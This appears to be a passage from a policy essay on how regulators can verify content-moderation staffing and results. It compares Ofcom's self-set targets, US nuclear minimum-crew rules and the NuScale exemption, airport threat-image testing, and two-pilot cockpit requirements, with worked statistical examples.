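Platforms might also recognise the organisations and handle their notices more carefully than others. Monitors can make this harder by sending some notices from ordinary accounts, as the researchers did when they reported fake intimate images to X. A large difference between the results for known organisations and ordinary users would be worth investigating.

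### Measuring what users see

Sending notices tests how a platform responds to posts that someone has already found. To learn how much harmful material users see, outsiders have to sample posts themselves. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners did this in 2025 for misinformation on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. They searched for posts on subjects such as health, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine, and drew random samples in which posts with more views were more likely to be selected. Professional fact-checkers then judged the posts.

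About 20% of the sampled posts on TikTok contained misinformation, compared with 13% on Facebook, 11% on X, 8% on both YouTube and Instagram, and 2% on LinkedIn. These figures are easier to compare than the recall scores that platforms calculate on samples they choose themselves, because the researchers sampled and judged posts the same way on every platform. They also included Slovak, which has about five million speakers, so outsiders can cover a small language if somebody funds the work.

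The percentages apply only to posts on the chosen subjects, so the TikTok figure means one in five posts about vaccines or migration, not one in five of all videos. Most misinformation is legal, and platforms' rules allow much of it, so the results don't measure how many violations moderators missed. A similar study of illegal threats would need far larger samples, because threats are much rarer.

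Such studies depend on access to public posts and view counts, which platforms can restrict. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Such restrictions can make these studies slow or expensive even when the platform can't influence the results.

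### Known cases in airport security

Airports face the same problem of counting what reviewers miss. Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so a screener's record contains hardly any real cases to grade. Many airports therefore use threat image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into a bag. The screener presses a button on spotting it, and a message explains that the threat was artificial. The software also records misses. The catch rate is

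*catch rate* = *projected threats spotted* ÷ *projected threats shown*

A screener who spots 40 of 50 projected threats has a catch rate of 80%, but with so few images the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Supervisors must also count how often the screener stops harmless bags, because someone who stopped every bag would catch every threat.

Testers could also avoid searching for real violations by inserting known ones into a platform's review queue. This would work for Hungarian as well as for English, as long as someone who knows Hungarian prepared the posts.

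Test results may be too favourable. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching simulated X-ray images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers who see many test posts may similarly be more alert than usual. Airport screeners can also come to recognise test images, so airports have to keep adding new ones.

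Covert tests cover more of the checkpoint than projected images do, because software places those images directly in front of the screener. Government agents pose as passengers and try to carry mock weapons or explosives through the checkpoint, which tests the equipment and the searches as well as the person at the screen. ABC News reported in 2015 that American agents had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts.

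Testing only a platform's reviewers can overstate how many violations the platform removes. Suppose its classifiers and users flag 60% of violations, and its reviewers recognise 90% of those they see. Testers who put known violations in the reviewers' queue would measure a catch rate of 90%, but the platform would remove only 54% of all violations (0.6 × 0.9). To measure the whole process, testers have to publish violating posts as ordinary users and check whether the platform removes them.

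Covert testing on a platform is difficult to do safely. Testers can't publish a convincing death threat where its target might read it. They could use new accounts without followers, but platforms often send posts with larger expected audiences to reviewers first. A test post might therefore wait longer for review than a real threat, which would make the platform look worse than it is. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by having the platform's engineers simulate an audience, but then the company would know about the test.

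### Whether inputs are easier to verify

Counting a platform's reviewers should be easier than grading its moderation decisions. An inspector with access to the imaginary platform's payroll could identify its five Hungarian reviewers, interview them and test their Hungarian in a day. Grading a sample of its Hungarian removals would take about 107 hours, and estimating how many violations it missed could take thousands.

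Audits have not yet shown that inputs such as moderator numbers are easy to verify. Meta miscalculated its moderator numbers in two reports, LinkedIn could not document how it calculated its figures, and X would not discuss its moderators' skills. These problems come more from poor records and unclear definitions than from the difficulty of counting. An inspector can verify a headcount only after the law has settled how to count contractors, people who work part of the week on other services, and people who know three languages. The Commission's template now settles some of these questions.

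Outsiders can test outcomes more easily than inputs. A researcher can send 100 notices in Hungarian and record which posts disappear, but cannot count the people who read the notices. Only someone with the legal power to inspect the company can easily verify its staffing figures. Employees can report that the figures are false, but they may see only their own team.

Checking some outcomes instead of inputs also takes less extra work than is often assumed. At 107 hours per language, grading removals in all 24 official languages would take about 2,600 hours for one service, or 5,100 for both Facebook and Instagram, which is roughly a quarter of the time that Meta's staff spent on the company's first audit. For missed violations, however, a headcount may be the only figure that an authority has the resources to check in every language.

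Auditors could start regrading removals without a change to the DSA itself. Article 37 already gives them access to the data they need, and the Commission can prescribe audit methods in its supplementary rules. It could require auditors to draw the sample themselves from the platform's past decisions and to use graders the platform does not employ.

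## Rules that combine resources with demonstrated results

A regulator that can check both staffing and results can use both in one rule. It can let a firm set its own targets and require it to have enough staff to meet them, as Britain does for online services. It can also set a minimum number of staff and let a firm use fewer if it proves that they can do the job, as the United States does for nuclear control rooms.

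### Staffing to meet a self-set target

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to reduce the risk of illegal content and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) recommends measures for doing so. Several apply only to large services and to those with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm.

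Under measure C4, these services should set and record targets for how quickly they act on suspected illegal content and how accurate their decisions are. They should balance the two and measure their performance. Time is counted from when a service has reason to suspect a post, for example because a user has complained, so the time before anybody notices the post is excluded, as it is with the removal deadlines.

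Under measure C6, the service should have enough moderation resources to meet those targets and enforce its own content policies. It has to consider which languages its British users need and how far outside events could suddenly increase the workload. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) gives elections and terrorist attacks as examples. Ofcom expects services to keep enough spare capacity to handle a surge without lowering their targets.

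A service that implements the measures recommended in the codes counts as complying with the related legal duties, a protection known as a safe harbour. A service may take a different approach, but Ofcom notes that it must then record what it did and how that meets the duties.

### Why Ofcom fixed no numbers

Ofcom considered prescribing in detail how services should moderate, or what results they should achieve. It decided that it had too little evidence for either, and that the right approach varied too much among the more than 100,000 services it expected the act to cover. It also feared that badly chosen requirements could increase harm. It instead adopted a largely management-based rule.

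Some critics wanted firmer requirements. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime, asked for clearer minimum standards for investment in moderation. The Marie Collins Foundation proposed a 24-hour target for removing images of child sexual abuse, and Lloyds Banking Group wanted time limits for reviewing certain reports of fraudulent advertisements. Meta objected to fixed response times because violations of the same kind can differ in complexity. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, and others feared that time targets would lead services to remove too much content.

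Ofcom replied that services may protect users better by reviewing the most harmful posts first, even if others wait longer. That is a good argument against one deadline for every post, but it is less convincing against a deadline for a single serious category, such as the one the Marie Collins Foundation proposed, because those posts would be near the front of the queue anyway.

Ofcom declined to specify which languages a service must cover, partly because a fluent speaker of a less common language may be less useful than somebody who understands Britain and its laws. It also chose not to require targets for users' exposure to harmful content, although Google called such a measure its "North Star" for YouTube. Exposure figures are a poor measure of harassment, because one person may receive all the abuse.

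### The problem of easy targets

A service could set itself targets of deciding within a month and getting no more than 30% of decisions wrong, and then meet both easily. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, warned that services might choose measures that make them look good. Ofcom accepted the concern but said it lacked the evidence to set baselines. It expects services to be able to justify their targets and explain how they balanced speed and accuracy.

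Even a target that seems strict can be vague. Twitch, a livestreaming service, told Ofcom that it aims to respond to reports about live video within ten minutes. In the first half of 2024 it did so for 76% of reports. If the target applies to the median report, Twitch met it easily, but if it applies to every report, Twitch missed it about a quarter of the time. Measure C4 doesn't specify which kind of target a service should set.

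Ofcom gives services more discretion over accuracy, letting them decide how to define it, and notes that some use appeals to do so. Pinterest pointed out that an accuracy target could tempt a service to reject valid appeals. Ofcom responded with a separate target for the accuracy of appeal decisions, which services also set themselves.

Letting platforms set their own targets can also penalise those that aim high. Suppose one platform aims for 95% accuracy and achieves 93%, while another aims for 85% and achieves 86%. The first moderates better but appears to have too few staff because it missed its target. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to set a lower target next year, which Ofcom's measures allow.

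The safe harbour makes this weakness more serious, because a service with very easy targets could claim to have implemented the measure. Ofcom could respond that such targets don't balance speed and accuracy at all. But since the codes contain no figures, it would have to show that the balance was unreasonable.

Ofcom can demand the targets and results that services record, and comparing them across similar services could eventually supply the baselines it lacked in 2024. If nine of ten comparable platforms decide on reported threats within a day, the tenth will find it hard to justify taking a week.

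The measures took effect in March 2025. Ofcom's fines that year were mainly for more basic failures, such as not answering its requests for information or not checking users' ages, so they did little to clarify how strict a target must be. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a firmer input rule that would require services to have human moderators available whenever users can livestream.

### Human review in proportion to accuracy

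Measure C9 ties the amount of human review to how well the software performs. It covers hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom recommends a kind that can also recognise slightly altered copies. Services should review the balance between precision and recall at least every six months.

People should check "an appropriate proportion" of the matches. In choosing that proportion, a service should consider the technology's accuracy and the importance of not sending false reports to the National Crime Agency, and give priority to matches that are more likely to be wrong. The service has to write down the proportion and its reasons, and record how many matches people checked and how many were false.

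Suppose software finds 1,000 matches a day and people check 50 of them at random. If one match in 1,000 is false, reviewers will find about nine false matches in six months, enough to show that the software is working well. If the false share rises to 2%, the software will produce about 20 false matches a day and the same amount of checking will catch only about one of them, so the service should then check many more.

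This is a more precise link than the one between C4 and C6, and resembles the personal slide limits for cervical screeners, which are also meant to depend on measured accuracy. But the service still chooses the proportion. Checking matches also can't reveal the images the software missed, so a service could cut its reviewers because of excellent precision even if its recall was poor. The six-monthly review of both measures is supposed to prevent that.

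### A minimum crew for American reactors

American nuclear regulation starts with a minimum number of operators. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the rules required one operator at the controls and a senior operator at the plant or on call, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). In 1983 the NRC introduced larger minimums for every shift in a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.54(m). The table shows how many licensed operators it requires when every reactor at a plant is running.

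| Plant | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791, 2005) explains the margin behind these figures. A plant should have enough operators to run it safely, "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them". The extra person may have little to do on a quiet shift, so measuring ordinary performance would make the position look wasteful.

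A company that wants a smaller crew must apply for an exemption and supply the evidence. NRC staff then conduct an eleven-step review to decide whether the public would be about as safe as with the standard crew. They look at the hardest conditions the crew could face, which tasks the software would perform, how long the remaining tasks take, and whether the proposed jobs conflict. For instance, a supervisor who has to operate equipment may lose track of the plant as a whole.

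The NRC calls validating the staffing plan the most important step. The company has to use simulators, experience at similar plants or computer models of human performance to show that the proposed crew can cope. Possible pass marks include omitting no action, starting a task within 60 seconds of an event, and exceeding normal task times by no more than 10%. The company should also measure mental workload and how well operators understand what is happening, because a crew can pass a test while working close to its limit.

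### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The staffing table did not cover such a plant. A separate rule required a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which would have meant up to 12 operators, according to the NRC's safety evaluation, published with NuScale's staffing plan (NuScale Power, 2021). NuScale first proposed six licensed operators, and later three.

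It tested the six-person crew in August 2016. Nuclear Engineering International reports that two crews each worked through three difficult scenarios in a simulator while licensed operators and human factors engineers observed them. The tests took two weeks, and the NRC audited one of them.

NuScale then repeated the exercise with two senior operators and one operator. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's panel of outside experts, describes the results. Two crews again faced three scenarios, drawn from events that included faults in several reactors and the loss of many control room displays. The crews completed their tasks in time and met all the other criteria. The NRC's staff checked that the simulator was realistic and that the crews had not seen the results of pilot tests.

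Two crews and three scenarios make only six runs. Crews that failed such scenarios 39% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all six. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so a failure rate on them would not apply to an ordinary shift. Still, the tests alone could not have justified the smaller crew.

Much of the plant's safety came from its design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that operators could easily shut down a reactor and leave it to cool without pumps. In the accidents the designers had to plan for, nobody would have to intervene for 72 hours, so an overloaded crew would have time to get help. Content moderation has no such protection, because a threat that nobody reviews stays online and keeps getting views.

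NuScale also dropped the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom the NRC had required at every plant after Three Mile Island. It argued that better displays, better-trained senior operators and less reliance on operator actions made the position unnecessary. The NRC approved the plan in May 2021. Its advisers agreed but recommended adding independent engineering expertise during the first plant's startup and early operation. They also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computer system, and wanted drills to include partial, confusing failures of the system as well as complete ones.

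Even with the approval, each future plant would have to apply for an exemption before running with three operators, and show that its finished control room had kept the features NuScale had tested. The NRC took a similar approach to a later NuScale design, the US460. Its control room was unfinished when the NRC reviewed it, so later checks have to confirm that the operators can keep the plant safe.

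### New reactors without a standard crew

Companies that license a reactor under the NRC's new framework, Part 53, propose the number, positions and qualifications of their operators themselves instead of starting from the table. The NRC explains that the table's figures reflect large water-cooled reactors and could require too many or too few people at other plants.

The review follows most of the same steps, but an applicant now has to give reasonable assurance that the crew can maintain the plant's safety functions, rather than show that it would be as safe as the old minimum crew. If the evidence is insufficient, reviewers identify what further analysis or changes the plan needs. They also check that the approved minimum will be binding, for example through the plant's technical specifications.

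Like Ofcom's design, Part 53 lets the firm propose the staffing, but the NRC has to accept the plan before the plant can operate. A British platform sets its targets and starts work, and Ofcom may examine them later.

The new rules also allow the engineer who advises the crew to work elsewhere and serve several plants of similar design, provided the workload is manageable. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to ten minutes. For rare languages, a regulator could similarly let several small platforms share someone who reads Maltese and must answer within ten minutes, instead of each employing a reader who is idle for most of the day.

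### Two pilots in the cockpit

European aviation rules require at least two pilots on commercial flights by jets and larger propeller aircraft. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two remain in the cockpit. Aircraft makers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, which would let two pilots fly some routes that now need three or four.

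A research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests would be as safe as current practice with today's cockpits. The lone pilot could fall ill or become drowsy, and nobody would be there to cross-check decisions. Toilet breaks would also be a problem, and the resting pilot might need several minutes to become fully alert after waking.

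The finding does not show that having one pilot in cruise would cause more accidents. Fatal accidents are so rare that neither side could easily prove its case from safety records. Because the burden of proof falls on those who want the smaller crew, the two-pilot requirement stays in place while the evidence is uncertain. If EASA had to prove that one pilot was dangerous before it could require two, the same evidence might lead it to allow one.

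The second pilot is also like the NRC's "one more" person. The extra person matters most when the first one fails, and a test of normal flying would rarely show that. NuScale could point to a plant that would stay safe for three days without operators, but an airliner can't stop in the air and wait for help.

### The two designs on the imaginary platform

Under rules like Ofcom's, the imaginary platform would begin by setting targets. Suppose it wants reviewers to get no more than 5% of flagged posts wrong and to finish each day's queue within 24 hours. If its tests show that Hungarian reviewers need 90 seconds a post to reach that accuracy, the 4,000 Hungarian posts require 6,000 minutes of work. If each reviewer works six hours a day, that takes 17 reviewers, and the platform has five. It would have to hire 12 more, improve its tools or set easier targets.

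The platform could avoid the problem by setting one target for all languages, because Hungarian posts are too small a share of the queue to move the average much. Ofcom asks services to consider languages when they decide on resources but does not ask for a separate accuracy target for each language. A law that required separate targets would close this gap, at least for languages with enough posts to measure.

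Suppose instead that the law requires twenty Hungarian reviewers on duty unless the platform proves that fewer would be enough. Twenty reviewers have 108 seconds for each of the 4,000 posts. The platform proposes to let a new classifier decide the 3,000 clearest posts and have its five reviewers spend the same 108 seconds on each of the other 1,000. It must then prove that the classifier decides those 3,000 posts as well as people would.

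To find out whether the smaller process is accurate enough, the regulator could randomly assign posts to it or to the twenty-person process and have outside experts grade samples of the decisions. If both processes had a true error rate of 5%, and the regulator would accept a rate up to two percentage points higher, the experts would need to grade about 1,900 decisions from each process for the platform to have an 80% chance of passing. With three graders each spending two minutes on every post, grading would take about 380 hours. The platform would also have to hire enough people to run the twenty-person process, a considerable cost if it hopes to do without them.

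Suppose the smaller team made one percentage point more errors. With samples of this size, its true error rate could be anywhere from 0.4 points lower to 2.4 points higher than the larger team's. Under the fixed minimum, the platform would have to keep all twenty reviewers because it had not proved that five were enough. The team of five would stay under self-set targets, since a regulator with the same results would struggle to prove that five were too few.

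The burden of proof therefore matters most where results are hardest to measure. A trial of this size would provide almost no evidence about failures as rare as a missed death threat. For such cases, the regulator might keep a small minimum requirement that no trial could remove, such as one reader of Hungarian on duty at all hours, and let the platform earn exemptions for routine work.

A fixed minimum protects users only if the initial number is sensible. Exemptions normally lower the requirement, because no platform will apply to prove that it needs thirty reviewers when the law requires twenty. The regulator would need the power to raise the minimum, and would then have to provide the evidence itself.

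The process also favours large firms. NuScale had its own simulator and trained crews, and nearly five years passed between its first staffing test and the approval of the three-person crew. A small platform with an excellent classifier might find it cheaper to employ extra staff than to prove it can do without them. Regulators could reduce the cost of proof by accepting a single trial for all platforms that use the same software and have similar posts.

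### When performance slips

Software that passes a trial can perform worse later, for example when users invent slang it doesn't recognise. Under Ofcom's measures, the service has to detect this through its own monitoring and then add resources. Large services exposed to several kinds of illegal harm should also have an independent internal team that checks whether their measures still work and reports to the board or an audit committee. If a service ignored the decline or weakened its target, Ofcom would have to discover that and show that the service's resources had become inadequate.

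An exemption can lapse automatically. Suppose outside graders check 400 Hungarian decisions each month, and the platform loses its exemption if more than 7% are wrong. If the true error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the check would detect it in the first month about 97% of the time. But a platform whose error rate stayed at 5% would also fail in about 3% of months, so it would have almost a one-in-three chance of losing the exemption within a year by chance. After a failed month, the regulator should therefore check a larger sample before withdrawing the exemption.

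If the decline is real, the platform can't find fifteen more Hungarian reviewers overnight. The regulator could require it to keep trained reviewers in other jobs and move them back when needed, much as Meta told Ofcom that it moves moderators between countries during surges. Until they arrive, the platform could show doubtful posts to fewer people. Nuclear plants have a simpler fallback because they can shut down their reactors when they don't have enough operators.
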